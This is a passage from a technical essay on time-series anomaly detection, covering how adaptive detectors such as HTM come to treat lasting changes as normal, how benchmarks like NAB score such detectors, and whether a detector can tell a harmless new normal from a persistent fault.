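Here $\tilde{\mu}_t$ is the average of the last ten raw scores, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of a much longer run of scores (8,000 in Ahmad and Purdy's experiments). $Q(z)$ is the probability that a value from a bell curve lies more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean. The detector raises an alarm when $L_t$ reaches 0.99999, which happens when the short average is about 4.26 standard deviations above the long one.

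The likelihood thus has its own adaptive baseline, made of scores instead of loads, so a lasting change can become normal even if HTM never learns to predict it.

Suppose that after the software release the server's load fluctuates in a way that HTM can't learn. HTM's raw scores used to average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and now average 0.6 with the same standard deviation. The table shows a typical short average over time, with one reading a minute.

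| Readings since the release | Mean of last 8,000 scores | Standard deviation | Average of last 10 scores | Likelihood | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | No |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.9999996 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.999992 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.99994 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.988 | No |
| 4,000 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.82 | No |
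| 8,000 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.5 | No |

The alarms start at the ninth reading and end after the 109th, less than two hours after the release. At that point HTM's predictions are still as bad as they were at the start, but bad predictions are no longer unusual enough to flag. After five and a half days, every score in the long run comes from after the release, and the likelihood is back at one half.

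As with the rolling mean and standard deviation of the load, the growing spread ends the alarms long before the window fills. The same limit is here $1/(1+4.26^2)$ of the window, or about 5.2%, which is 417 of 8,000 readings.

Numenta's software differs slightly from the published formula. *Anomaly Likelihood Scorer*, an R version of its code, calculates the long-run standard deviation from ten-reading averages, which vary less than single scores. In the example, this would extend the alarms to around 385 readings, close to the limit. With the default history of 8,640 scores, a month of data at five-minute intervals, the limit is about a day and a half. A reply in the forum thread *Clarification on anomaly score and anomalylikelihood* confirms that a longer history makes the detector adapt more slowly.

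In one of the white paper's examples, a software error made the spikes in a noisy measurement more frequent. Numenta's product flagged the change, and the company fixed the error a day later. If nobody had fixed it, the default settings would have ended the alarms within about another half day.

The code may also stop alerting an operator after a single alarm, well before either kind of absorption is complete. Its comments describe a filter that keeps the first extreme likelihood in an unbroken run and lowers the rest to 0.999, below the alarm threshold. This avoids repeated notifications about one event, but the operator cannot tell from the end of the notifications whether the problem has ended.

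On Numenta's forum, koichi (2018) pointed out that the software's likelihood never fell below one half, and suspected a misuse of the function $Q$. The reply was that this was deliberate, because the code treats scores far below the mean as just as unusual as scores far above it. A stream that suddenly becomes easy to predict therefore also raises an alarm. Once scores of 0.6 have become usual on the server, a repair that returns them to 0.1 puts them five standard deviations below the mean, and the detector flags the change.

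### What users asked

Some of Numenta's users saw that continued learning could make a detector stop flagging repeated anomalies. Rooker (2015) worried on the company's mailing list that a recurring anomaly would score lower each time until it no longer triggered a notification. People could recognise an obvious fault without the detector, but they needed it for anomalies too subtle to notice themselves. In *Once the nupic has seen an anomaly, why doesn't it show it*, a user of NuPIC, Numenta's open-source HTM software, wanted to detect irregular heartbeats and asked whether HTM would learn them as normal. The first person to reply said it would. In another thread, *Abnormal vs new normal*, catanit asked whether a hacker could repeat an attack until HTM stopped flagging it. The person who replied called this a possible problem for any model that learns continuously.

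The usual advice was to train HTM on normal data and then switch learning off. Alex Lavin tried this on Hot Gym, one of NuPIC's sample data sets. With learning always on, HTM flagged two anomalies. When he switched learning off at record 2,000, it flagged 38 more, but when he waited until record 3,000, it flagged only the original two. He concluded that the method is reliable only after enough training. The 38 extra anomalies were probably ordinary patterns that HTM had not yet learned, although the test had no labels to confirm this. Lavin also didn't test whether switching learning off would keep a recurring fault flagged, which was Rooker's concern.

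A reply to the heartbeat question warned that a fixed model would not adapt to gradual changes, but said this might be useful to someone who wanted to detect such changes once they had added up.

The likelihood keeps adapting even after HTM's learning is switched off. *Anomaly Likelihood Scorer* keeps its history of scores outside the model and updates their mean and standard deviation every 100 readings. A fixed model would go on giving an irregular heartbeat a high raw score, but if most beats became irregular, high scores would become usual and the alarms would stop. To keep a lasting change flagged, an operator would have to freeze both the model and the statistics of its scores.

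Users also considered more selective ways to learn:

- A user in *Learning Normal & Ignoring Anomalous Behavior* tried switching learning off whenever HTM flagged the input, and reported poor results without giving figures. One difficulty with this rule is that HTM can never learn a harmless new pattern if it skips every example of it.
- Rooker considered having people trace the cause of each anomaly, delete the records of harmful ones and retrain HTM on what was left. This would depend on people classifying anomalies correctly, and a second copy of HTM would have to keep watch during retraining, which might take up to eight hours.
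- A user in *Online anomaly detection(Sequence abnormality)* asked whether feedback could return HTM's links to their strength before an anomaly. NuPIC's design doesn't allow this, according to the reply, but anomalies should be rare enough for later learning to correct the links. That answer doesn't help with a fault that recurs every night.
- Several people suggested running a learning and a non-learning model side by side.

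People replying in two of the threads suggested that these users needed classification instead of anomaly detection. A classifier assigns patterns to named categories, so it can flag a harmful pattern, such as an irregular heartbeat, even after that pattern has become completely familiar. But someone has to specify in advance which patterns are harmful, and nobody can do that for a new kind of fault. Numenta had experimented with using HTM to classify sequences, but the company replied that it did not yet have a great solution.

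### Detectors that forecast or reconstruct

HTM is no longer typical of the field. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), a survey, describes a move from statistical and early machine learning methods to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Methods based on large language models have been the fastest-growing area of research since 2024. Some researchers still use HTM. For example, *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025) combines it with statistical tests for drift.

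Many deep learning detectors either forecast the next reading and score the error, or reconstruct their input. Autoencoders, a common type of network for reconstruction, compress a stretch of readings into a few numbers and rebuild the readings from them. They rebuild patterns like those in their training data well and others badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt readings can serve as an anomaly score. If the operator regularly retrains either kind of detector on recent data, a lasting change enters the training data and the anomaly score for that change falls.

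This kind of absorption happens in steps, one at each retraining. Suppose a forecaster learns the server's usual load for each time of day, and the operator retrains it every week on the last three weeks of data. Just after a retraining, the 3 a.m. load rises permanently from 40% to 60%. A model that minimises squared error will forecast the average of the 3 a.m. loads in its training data, which is 46.7% after one week, 53.3% after two and 60% after three. The error falls from 20 points to 13.3, then 6.7, then zero. If the detector raises an alarm whenever the error exceeds 6 points, it flags the 3 a.m. load every night for three weeks and stops after the third retraining.

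A flexible network may accept the change sooner if its input shows which pattern applies. It can learn to predict 60% after an hour at 60% and 40% after an hour at 40%, even if most of its training data predates the change. An autoencoder can likewise learn to rebuild both patterns.

Cui and colleagues' experiments show how much the training data matter when old and new patterns conflict. They compared HTM with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network designed for sequences. In the taxi test, they retrained the LSTM every week on the latest 1,000 to 6,000 readings, or three weeks to four months of data. Its error stayed high for much longer than HTM's. In a test with artificial sequences, they swapped the endings of pairs of sequences, so the same beginning led to a different ending. An LSTM retrained on the last 9,000 elements recovered slowly because its data contained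 both endings. One retrained on only the last 1,000 recovered sooner but predicted less accurately. A third LSTM adjusted its weights after every element and recovered quickly, like HTM, so learning a new pattern quickly doesn't depend on HTM's brain-inspired design.

Researchers are now adapting foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many data sets. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) adapts them to anomaly detection, and *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reviews ways of adjusting them after their initial training. *CALM* (2025) is a framework that uses a large language model to help detectors adapt continuously to a stream. Training a foundation model further on recent readings can lead it to accept a lasting change, as any other retraining can. Like any network that forecasts from the last few readings, the model may also accept the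 change without further training.

Ahmad and Purdy note that the anomaly likelihood works with any algorithm that produces a score. It tends to accept lasting changes as normal whichever algorithm it is used with. If a detector sets its alarm threshold from the mean and spread of its recent errors, it will eventually accept a steady error of any size, even if nobody retrains the model that makes the errors.

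## Do benchmarks reward a detector for falling silent?

Researchers compare anomaly detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of data with labelled anomalies and a scoring rule. When a change lasts, a detector's score depends on what the labels mark. An onset label marks the moment the change began, so a detector that reports that moment and then stops raising alarms has missed nothing. A duration label covers the whole period of the change, so every reading in it without an alarm counts as a miss.

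### One credit for each change

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB) uses onset labels. Lavin and Ahmad introduced it in the same 2015 paper in which they wrote that a behaviour stops being anomalous if it persists. NAB has 58 files with about 365,000 readings from sources such as servers, industrial sensors, road traffic and Twitter. Some files are artificial, and several contain no anomalies. People labelled the files by hand, and a program combined their labels. A detector can learn from the first 15% of each file before scoring starts, and must use the same settings for every file.

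NAB places a window around each labelled onset, with the onset in the middle. Together, the windows in a file cover 10% of its length. Only the earliest alarm in a window earns credit, and NAB ignores any others there. Every alarm outside the windows counts as false. With the standard settings, the value of an alarm is

$$\sigma(y) = \frac{2}{1+e^{5y}} - 1$$

where $y$ is the alarm's distance from the end of the window, measured in window lengths and negative inside the window. An alarm at the start of the window earns 0.99, one at the labelled onset earns 0.85, and one at the very end earns nothing. After the window the value is negative, and it is close to −1 one window length later. NAB multiplies these negative values by a weight that sets the cost of a false alarm.

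An example in the paper shows how large the weight is. A detection worth 0.9999 and three false alarms with values of −1, −0.8093 and −1 give a total of 0.6909. The weight $w$ therefore satisfies

$$0.9999 - 2.8093\,w = 0.6909$$

which gives $w = 0.11$. A false alarm long after the window costs about 0.11 of a detection, so nine of them cancel one. Lavin and Ahmad chose the weights so that a detector flagging a random tenth of all readings would score zero on average.

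Suppose a NAB file contained two weeks of the example server's load, with the new release halfway through as its only anomaly. The file would have 20,160 readings and a window of 2,016, which would end 16.8 hours after the release. The table shows the scores of three detectors that all raise their first alarm at the release. It uses a typical reading and ignores chance alarms.

| Baseline | Alarms last | Alarms after the window | Score |
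|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential average, λ = 0.01 | 2 hours | 0 | 0.85 |
| Exponential average, λ = 0.001 | 20 hours | 196 | −1.7 |
| Frozen at 40% | 7 days | 9,072 | −936 |

A detector loses at most one point for missing the release altogether, so it scores worse if it keeps flagging the new load for 20 hours than if it never flags it. The 16.8-hour limit comes from the length of the file, not from the server or the release, and would double in a four-week file. In practice the losses would be smaller, because NAB chooses the alarm threshold that gives each detector its best total score, and a detector with many late alarms would get a higher threshold.

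Singh and Olinsky criticised the scoring soon after it appeared. *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018) summarises their objections, including window sizes fixed in advance, "magic numbers" and the lack of a lower bound, which makes a score of −936 possible. According to *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021), they also showed that the score over-rewards avoiding false alarms and lets a detector miss many anomalies.

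*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) raises the objection that matters most for lasting changes, which is that NAB penalizes a cluster of false alarms far from any window about as much as the same number scattered over months. But a person may be able to dismiss the whole cluster at once, while scattered alarms interrupt work repeatedly. An early version of NAB's rules avoided this problem. Numenta's instructions counted repeated alarms about one anomaly as spam, and added that "lots of spam is only marginally worse than any spam". They also labelled the first two hours of a new, stable pattern as ambiguous, after which the pattern presumably counted as normal.

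NAB's score rewards a detector for not repeating its alarms, but a detector can avoid repeats without accepting the change as normal. A detector with a frozen baseline could raise one alarm at the release, record it, and raise no more while the load stayed near 60%. It would also score 0.85. Numenta's own code filters out repeated notifications, which has a similar effect even if HTM hasn't yet learned the new pattern.

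### A server and a machine

In Lavin and Ahmad's first results, HTM, a sequence-learning detector from their company, Numenta, scored 64.7. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. Twitter's detector scored 47.1, and Etsy's Skyline, a group of simple detectors that vote, scored 35.7. On a later Numenta scoreboard, a detector called ARTime led with 74.9, and HTM had risen to about 70. HTM scored only 53.6 without the anomaly likelihood, so this second adaptive baseline added about 16 points. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They also called for some caution at the time, because Numenta had designed both the benchmark and HTM, which led the first results.

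One benchmark file records the processor load of a production server, with a brief spike and later a lasting shift. HTM, Skyline and Twitter's detector all caught the spike. HTM and Skyline also flagged the shift and then adapted to it, while Twitter's detector kept raising alarms for several days. Ahmad and Purdy report that Skyline, which adapted fastest, scored highest on this file.

Twitter's detector uses robust statistics, which probably helps explain why it kept flagging the change for so long. It could raise only a few alarms, however, because Lavin and Ahmad had limited it to flagging 0.2% of the readings in any file, or eight in a file of 4,000.

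Numenta's staff present the server file as evidence for the value of continuous learning. In *Numenta Anomaly Benchmark*, a Domino Data Lab article about testing the detectors on Domino's platform, they wrote that the shift "requires algorithms to adjust to a new normal behavior". Under the benchmark's labels, a detector gets the same score whether the new load was harmless or came from a stuck process. If it was harmless, detectors were right to adjust, and the later alarms from Twitter's detector were a nuisance, but if a stuck process had caused it, those alarms would have been the only ones still pointing to the problem.

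The other file comes from the industrial machine with the planned shutdown, the subtle change and the catastrophic failure. It contains the temperature of one internal component, recorded every five minutes from December 2013 to February 2014. An engineer who worked on the machine identified the anomalies. *Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* (2020) lists the dates of NAB's windows, which put the subtle change on 28 January and the failure on 8 February, eleven days later.

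Of the three detectors, only HTM caught the subtle change, a temporal anomaly in which no single reading was unusual. All three caught the failure itself, but HTM and Skyline did so hours before Twitter's detector. *Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* also tested a detector called SCAPA, which looks for single unusual readings and periods of unusual behaviour. It flagged the subtle change on the evening of 28 January, ten days before the failure.

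The window around the subtle change closes on 29 January, and the one around the failure opens on 7 February. NAB counts any alarm in the nine days between them as false. Repeating the alarm once a day would lower a detector's score by 0.97 points, about the most it could gain by catching the change. An alarm at every reading would lower the score by about 270 points.

If the change lasted through those nine days and nobody acted on the first alarm, the reminders would have been the most useful output from a detector. On the server, someone who has investigated the new load and accepted it wants no more alarms. NAB treats the two files the same way because an onset label records when behaviour changed but not whether anyone has dealt with it.

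### When the label covers the whole fault

Many other benchmarks use duration labels. SWaT, for example, comes from a small water treatment plant that researchers built for security tests and then attacked. Its labels mark the readings during each attack as anomalous. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses SWaT and eight other datasets in which every reading has a label.

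The simplest way to score a detector on such data treats each reading separately, as Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*. Precision is the share of flagged readings that have an anomaly label, and recall is the share of labelled readings that the detector flagged. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

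Suppose a fault holds the server's load at 60% for six hours, until an engineer repairs it. The label covers 360 readings. The table again uses typical readings and a threshold of 3.

| Baseline | Flagged during the fault | Flagged after the repair | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 40% | 360 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Exponential average, λ = 0.01, fixed band | 120 | 118 | 50% | 33% | 0.40 |
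| Rolling mean and standard deviation, window of 100 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 3% | 0.05 |

The adaptive baselines lose points twice, first because they stop flagging the fault while it is still going on, and then because they flag the return to 40%, which is labeled normal. If this were the only anomaly in a two-week NAB file, all three detectors would score 0.85, because every alarm would fall inside the window.

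For years, many researchers scored detectors against duration labels using a convention called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one reading in a labelled period, point adjustment counts the whole period as flagged. In the example, this raises the F-score of the rolling mean and standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.99, although the detector was silent for all but ten minutes of a six-hour fault. In effect, point adjustment turns a duration label into an onset label, so silence during the rest of the fault doesn't lower the detector's score. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a newer detector, drops the convention because it can inflate scores and prevent fair comparison. Mao and colleagues don't use it either.

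Researchers have also scored NAB's files in this way. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of scoring methods, notes that few people use NAB's score but many use its data with other measures. This treats NAB's windows as labels of how long each anomaly lasts, which they were never meant to be. According to *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with Mondrian Pólya Forests on Data Streams* (2020), a detector then loses points for staying silent at the start of a window, when behaviour may still be normal, and for quickly returning to normal after the anomaly.

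Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two detectors, even when the data, labels and alarms stay the same. In the two-week file with the software release, the exponential average with λ = 0.01 flags 120 of the 2,016 readings in the window and none outside it, for an F-score of 0.11. The frozen baseline flags half the window and the whole week after the release, for a higher F-score of 0.17. Under NAB's own rule, the exponential average scored 0.85 and the frozen baseline scored −936.

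Some measures fall between the two kinds of label. *Precision and Recall for Time Series* defines versions of precision and recall for whole periods. They can count whether a detector flagged any of a period, how much of it, which part, and in how many pieces. The researcher sets the weights, which determine how much the score drops if the detector later falls silent. If all the weight is on flagging any of the period, a detector can flag one reading and stop without losing recall.

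The usual metric today is the Volume Under the Surface (VUS). It adds a tolerance zone before and after each labelled period, gives partial credit for alarms in that zone, and averages the result over many zone widths and all alarm thresholds. This helps a detector that is slightly early or late, and it suits data in which people disagree about where an anomaly begins. It gives little help to a detector that falls silent in the middle of a long fault, because the labelled readings it misses still lower its recall.

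The tolerance zone in VUS can also inflate results. Sylligardos and colleagues found that random anomaly scores got 0.03 on average without a tolerance zone, but 0.16 with zones of up to 128 readings. They propose choosing the zone for each anomaly and detector by comparison with chance, which lowers the random result to 0.04.

### Doubtful labels

A detector's score is only as reliable as the benchmark's labels, whichever measure researchers use. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined popular benchmarks from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA, and a research group's collection called OMNI. They argued that most of the series had at least one of four flaws: anomalies that were too easy to find, too many anomalies, wrong labels, or anomalies bunched near the end of the data. They could solve 316 of Yahoo's 367 series with a single line of code,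 and said that most of Numenta's examples were just as easy.

Some of Wu and Keogh's examples of wrong labels involve changes that last. In one Yahoo series, the measurement becomes constant, but the label covers only part of the constant stretch. They object that "literally nothing has changed" between the labelled part and the rest. In another series, the behaviour changes dramatically after about 50 nearly identical cycles, and the labels then switch rapidly between anomalous and normal. They compare this to calling a crashed car normal each time it is upright as it tumbles down a highway, and they propose a single continuous label instead.

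Both objections make sense if a label should cover the whole duration of a change. But someone who shared Lavin and Ahmad's definition might deliberately label only the beginning of a constant stretch, because the rest resembles the data just before it. Some of what looks like careless labelling may therefore reflect a disagreement about what an anomaly is. This does not explain the rapidly switching labels, which fit neither view.

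NAB's file of New York taxi demand has a different problem, which is that some of its anomalies are unlabelled. The five labelled ones are the city's marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day and large street protests. They also attribute the anomaly labelled as the marathon to the clocks changing that day. A detector that found only the unlabelled events would score very badly on this file even though it had worked well.

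Very long anomalies are also a problem. In three of NASA's test files, one continuous anomaly fills more than half the data, and in about a dozen others one fills at least a third. Wu and Keogh consider this unrealistic, since anomalies should be rare. Long anomalies can also make a common alarm threshold too high to reach. Sylligardos and colleagues give this threshold as the mean of a detector's anomaly scores plus three standard deviations. Suppose a perfect detector scores every anomalous reading 1 and every normal reading 0. If half the readings are anomalous, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the threshold is 2 and the detector never raises an alarm. The same happens whenever anomalies fill more than a tenth of the data, which is also the limit for the rolling mean and standard deviation. An evaluation can therefore count a lasting fault as missed even when the detector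 has not adapted to it.

Wu and Keogh urged researchers to abandon all four benchmarks and offered a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive. Each of its test series contains exactly one anomaly, and a detector only has to output the most likely location. The results are easy to interpret, but the archive doesn't test whether the detector would still flag the anomaly a day later. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) also points out that the archive contains only series that track a single variable.

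Wu and Keogh concede that the people who made the older benchmarks may have had information that the data do not show. For example, the labels in the machine file come from an engineer who knew the machine. Later researchers mostly cleaned up the old collections instead of abandoning them. The best-known result is TSB-AD, which Liu and Paparrizos published in 2024. According to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), it combines 1,070 series from 40 collections and separates the files for tuning a detector from those for testing it. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) adds that the selection removed series with labelling errors or too little context to recognise an anomaly.

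Even after the cleaning, *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) left out the NAB and Yahoo files in TSB-AD, among others, because of problems with their quality. TAB, a benchmark that Qiu and colleagues published in 2025, focuses more on procedure. Mao and colleagues credit it with documenting inconsistencies in how researchers split data, set thresholds and use point adjustment. They also caution that benchmark labels are not "a perfect semantic notion of normality".

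Even with better labels, these benchmarks do not test detectors well on lasting changes. *PaAno+* (2026) reports that only 4.5% of the readings in TSB-AD's single-measurement test series are anomalous, and 5.0% in its multi-measurement series. Parrino and colleagues looked for drift in the 17 collections behind the multi-measurement series and found none in five of them. They knew of no earlier streaming benchmark that tested anomaly detection on real data with identified drift, so they built one from the series where they had found drift.

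Many studies also give a detector information it would not have in live use. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* assumes the complete series is available from the start, and rescales each series by its overall mean and standard deviation. Over the server's two weeks, with the release halfway through, the load has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10.2 points. Loads of 40% and 60% are then both 0.98 standard deviations from the mean, so the new load looks as normal as the old one from the first minute.

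## Can a detector tell a new normal from a lasting fault?

A detector that reads only the server's load sometimes can't tell a new normal from a lasting fault. Suppose a harmless software release and a stuck process would both raise the load from 40% to 60%, equally suddenly and with the same noise afterwards. The detector would receive the same numbers in both cases, so it would treat them the same way. It would either accept the stuck process as normal or keep raising alarms about the harmless release.

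### When two causes produce the same readings

Adding chance to the rule doesn't help. Say the rule accepts the new load with probability $a$ when a release caused it. If a stuck process produces readings with the same statistics, the rule accepts those with probability $a$ too. It therefore keeps flagging the harmless release with probability $1-a$ and accepts the fault with probability $a$:

$$(1-a) + a = 1$$

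The two error rates always add up to 100%. A longer record or a larger neural network can lower one rate only by raising the other.

Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, call this ambiguity "inherent" wherever drift and anomalies occur together. They point out that a recurring anomaly can look regular enough to be mistaken for the start of a new normal pattern. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MORA*, also start from the observation that drift and anomalies both first appear to a detector as departures from what it has learned.

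By Bayes' rule, the odds that a change is a fault, given the data, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are under a fault than under a release. Here the ratio is 1, so if one in ten such rises at this company has been a fault, the chance is still one in ten after any number of readings at 60%. Whether to keep flagging then depends on how much harm each mistake does. If accepting a fault does twenty times as much harm as continuing to flag a harmless release, flagging does less harm on average whenever more than one rise in 21 is a fault. Both the fault rate and the relative harm have to come from outside the stream.

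How long a change lasts can help distinguish a fault from a harmless change, but only if the two tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose 10% of rises are faults and the rest come from harmless releases. If staff repair nine faults in ten within a week and never reverse a harmless release, a rise that has lasted a week has only about a 1% chance of being a fault. The chance falls because people respond to the alarms. If nobody does, faults last as long as the effects of releases, and the chance stays at 10%. A detector that accepts whatever lasts is therefore safest where people have already been checking its alarms.

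### Where the causes differ

The argument requires the two sets of readings to have exactly the same statistics. With enough data, even a small difference is enough to defeat it. The smallest possible sum of the two error rates is

$$1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two causes give to any one event. Suppose releases always took the server to an average of 60% and stuck processes always took it to 62%, with the usual standard deviation of 2 points. After one reading, the error rates still add up to at least 62%. After 25 independent readings, the best rule gets the sum down to about 1%.

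The shape of a change can distinguish a new normal from a lasting fault. Suppose load follows the number of requests, ranging from 30% at night to 50% in the afternoon. A release that needs 1.5 times as much processing per request would raise those figures to 45% and 75%. A stuck process that uses a constant 20 percentage points would raise them to 50% and 70%. Load averages 60% in both cases, but the daily swing is 30 points with the release and 20 with the stuck process, so a day of readings would show which it is.

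Even so, the readings only show whether the extra work grows with the number of requests or stays constant. A release can add a constant background job, and a programming error can slow every request. The shape of the increase is evidence of a fault only if someone knows what this company's releases and faults usually look like.

Changes that look alike in one measurement can differ in others. *Cyber Dynamics I* (Rahman, Bandara and Shetty, 2026) notes that on a computer network, a burst of backup traffic can move about as much data as a theft, and a wave of software patches can open about as many connections as an attacker scanning for weaknesses. The paper therefore describes each period of network activity with several quantities, including how busy the network is, which machines communicate with which, and how long those connections persist. An attacker may leave the total volume unchanged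 but still has to set up new routes for commands or stolen data. Rahman and colleagues report that this description separated anomalies from normal traffic better than measures of disorder alone.

On the server, a list of running processes would probably be the most useful addition. A count of failed requests would also help by showing the effects of the change. If response times and error counts stay where they were, the extra load is not hurting users yet. Even with these additions, a detector cannot distinguish two causes that produce the same measurements. An intruder who copies files to the usual backup address at the usual hour is trying to match the measurements of a normal backup.

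### Learning only from readings that look normal

Many adaptive detectors use a selective update rule, learning only from observations that score as normal. This is meant to let them follow gradual drift without learning anomalies. The table shows roughly how long a typical server reading continues to raise an alarm after a lasting shift under this rule, using the exponential average with λ = 0.01 and a fixed band of three standard deviations (σ) on either side.

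| Shift | Learning from every reading | Learning only from unflagged readings |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ, to 48% | 29 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 5σ, to 50% | 51 minutes | 14 hours |
| 6σ, to 52% | 69 minutes | 6.5 days |
| 10σ, to 60% | 2 hours | Never, in practice |

After a 4σ shift, about one reading in six still falls inside the band by chance. Those readings raise the baseline, which brings more readings inside the band, until the baseline reaches the new average. After the 10σ release, a reading would have to be 7σ below the new average to fall inside the band, which would happen about once in 1.5 million years, so the server stays flagged permanently, even if the release is harmless.

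If the filter is loosened so that the detector learns from anything that scores below 12, the detector accepts the release in two hours, but it accepts a stuck process that causes an equally large change just as quickly. The setting determines how large a change the detector will learn, whether or not the change is a fault. The filter also doesn't stop the detector from learning slow faults, because a load that climbs gradually stays close enough to the baseline to pass.

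*When Normality Shifts* (2026) describes the same dilemma for tables of records instead of streams. Its detector refines itself on the new, unlabelled records before assessing them, so it has to learn the changed normal records without learning the anomalies among them. It then flags the highest-scoring records, up to a fixed share based on an assumption about how common anomalies are. If that share is 5% and a fault has affected 20% of the records, at least three quarters of the affected records pass as normal, however well the detector ranks them.

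In *When Model Meets New Normals*, Kim, Park and Choo (2023) applied selective updating to neural networks with a method called M2N2. M2N2 uses test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps learning from the unlabelled data it is assessing. After each window of readings, it adjusts an autoencoder to reduce the reconstruction error on only those readings that scored below the alarm threshold.

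M2N2 also adapts by subtracting a running estimate of the trend from each window before passing the window to the network. The estimate is an exponential average, updated once per window, with a weight of γ on its old value. It uses every reading, including flagged ones. Kim, Park and Choo explain that the flagged readings are needed because the detector may flag normal readings after a large change, and without them the estimate would never reach the new level.

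M2N2 thereby avoids getting stuck after a release, but its trend estimate absorbs a lasting fault as any moving average does. With windows of ten readings, the estimate comes within 6 points of the server's new load in about two hours if γ = 0.9, and in about twelve weeks if γ = 0.9999. A research team that later tested M2N2 tried values of γ across this whole range and chose among them based on benchmark performance.

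On those terms M2N2 works fairly well. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. M2N2 raised the autoencoder's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 on the SWaT water treatment data, and from 0.49 to 0.62 on WADI, which comes from a similar test plant. Kim, Park and Choo chose several of their data sets because normal behaviour in them had shifted, which is where adaptation should help most. The gain was marginal on credit card transactions, which had little drift.

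### Other grounds for accepting a change

A low anomaly score is a crude basis for deciding whether a detector should learn from a reading. Three newer methods use other evidence: resemblance to past false alarms, frequency in the recent past, and the longer trend.

In *CANDI*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026) argue that M2N2's selection discards the most useful examples. A false alarm is a normal reading that the network has not learned to reconstruct, so it shows where the network needs to improve. CANDI tries to find such readings among the flagged ones. Before the detector is deployed, the researchers run it on a separate stretch of normal data and set the threshold so that a small share of the readings exceeds it. The readings above the threshold are known false alarms, and CANDI stores the network's compressed description of each. Later, when a reading raises an alarm, CANDI compares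 its description with the stored ones, measuring distance relative to the normal spread of the data. If the description is very close to a stored one, CANDI treats the reading as another false alarm and learns from it. CANDI also learns from some unflagged readings with middling scores.

This extends the baseline only toward unusual readings like those that normal data had already produced. On the server, the known false alarms would be occasional readings of 46% or 47% from the months before the release. If CANDI compared loads directly, a reading of 60% would resemble none of them, so the release would stay flagged. A reading that resembles a known false alarm can also be a real anomaly. On two servers that Kim, Mok and colleagues examined, about 10% and 25% of the flagged samples that CANDI selected were real anomalies.

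Their figures for the first of those servers are worse than that percentage makes them look. When the unflagged samples are counted too, CANDI learned from 675 of the 943 anomalous samples in the test. Anomalies made up 3.5% of what it learned from and 4.0% of the whole test, so its selection was barely better than a random one. The selection worked better on the second server, where anomalies made up 1.6% of what CANDI learned from and 5.4% of the whole test.

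Park and colleagues' detector, AnDri, relies on how often patterns have occurred recently. Its baseline is a collection of patterns, each a typical stretch of readings with two limits. The distance limit sets how similar a new stretch must be to count as a match, and the frequency limit sets how well recent stretches must match, on average, for the pattern to stay active. AnDri scores each new stretch by its distance from the nearest active pattern. A pattern that stops occurring becomes inactive, but AnDri keeps it in memory and can reactivate it without relearning it.

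If no pattern is active, AnDri looks for groups of similar stretches in its recent window, which holds 20 stretches by default. It adds a group as a new normal pattern if the group is large enough and different enough from the existing patterns. Because AnDri only groups stretches that are close together in time, a pattern can qualify even if it is rare over the full year. Park and colleagues give the example of summer rain in Wabush, a town in Labrador, Canada, which was frequent in August 2024 but would look anomalous against a full year of records.

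AnDri would barely detect the software release, because it subtracts the average from each stretch before comparing them. A steady load of 60% therefore matches a steady load of 40%, and only stretches that include the jump stand out. A change of shape is a fairer test. Suppose each stretch is an hour long and the server's previously steady load begins to rise and fall once an hour. Within about a day, the steady pattern would become inactive and AnDri would add the hourly rise and fall as normal. It would do this whether the cause was a scheduled report or a program that crashed and restarted every hour.

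A detector can keep flagging a brief, recurring fault for longer than one that never stops. HTM, the sequence-learning detector, accepted a nightly backup after four nights. With one-hour stretches, AnDri would probably keep flagging it, because the other 23 hours keep the steady pattern active and AnDri only looks for new patterns when none is active. In one of Park and colleagues' examples from California road traffic, three isolated anomalies resembled an inactive pattern but didn't reactivate it.

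MORA, the detector of Mou and colleagues, doesn't learn at all while it runs. Instead it reconstructs the latest short window of readings twice, once from that window alone and once from a much longer window ending at the same moment. If the longer history makes the reconstruction better, MORA treats part of the deviation as explained:

$$S = S_{\text{loc}} - \gamma\,\max(S_{\text{loc}} - S_{\text{ctx}},\ 0)$$

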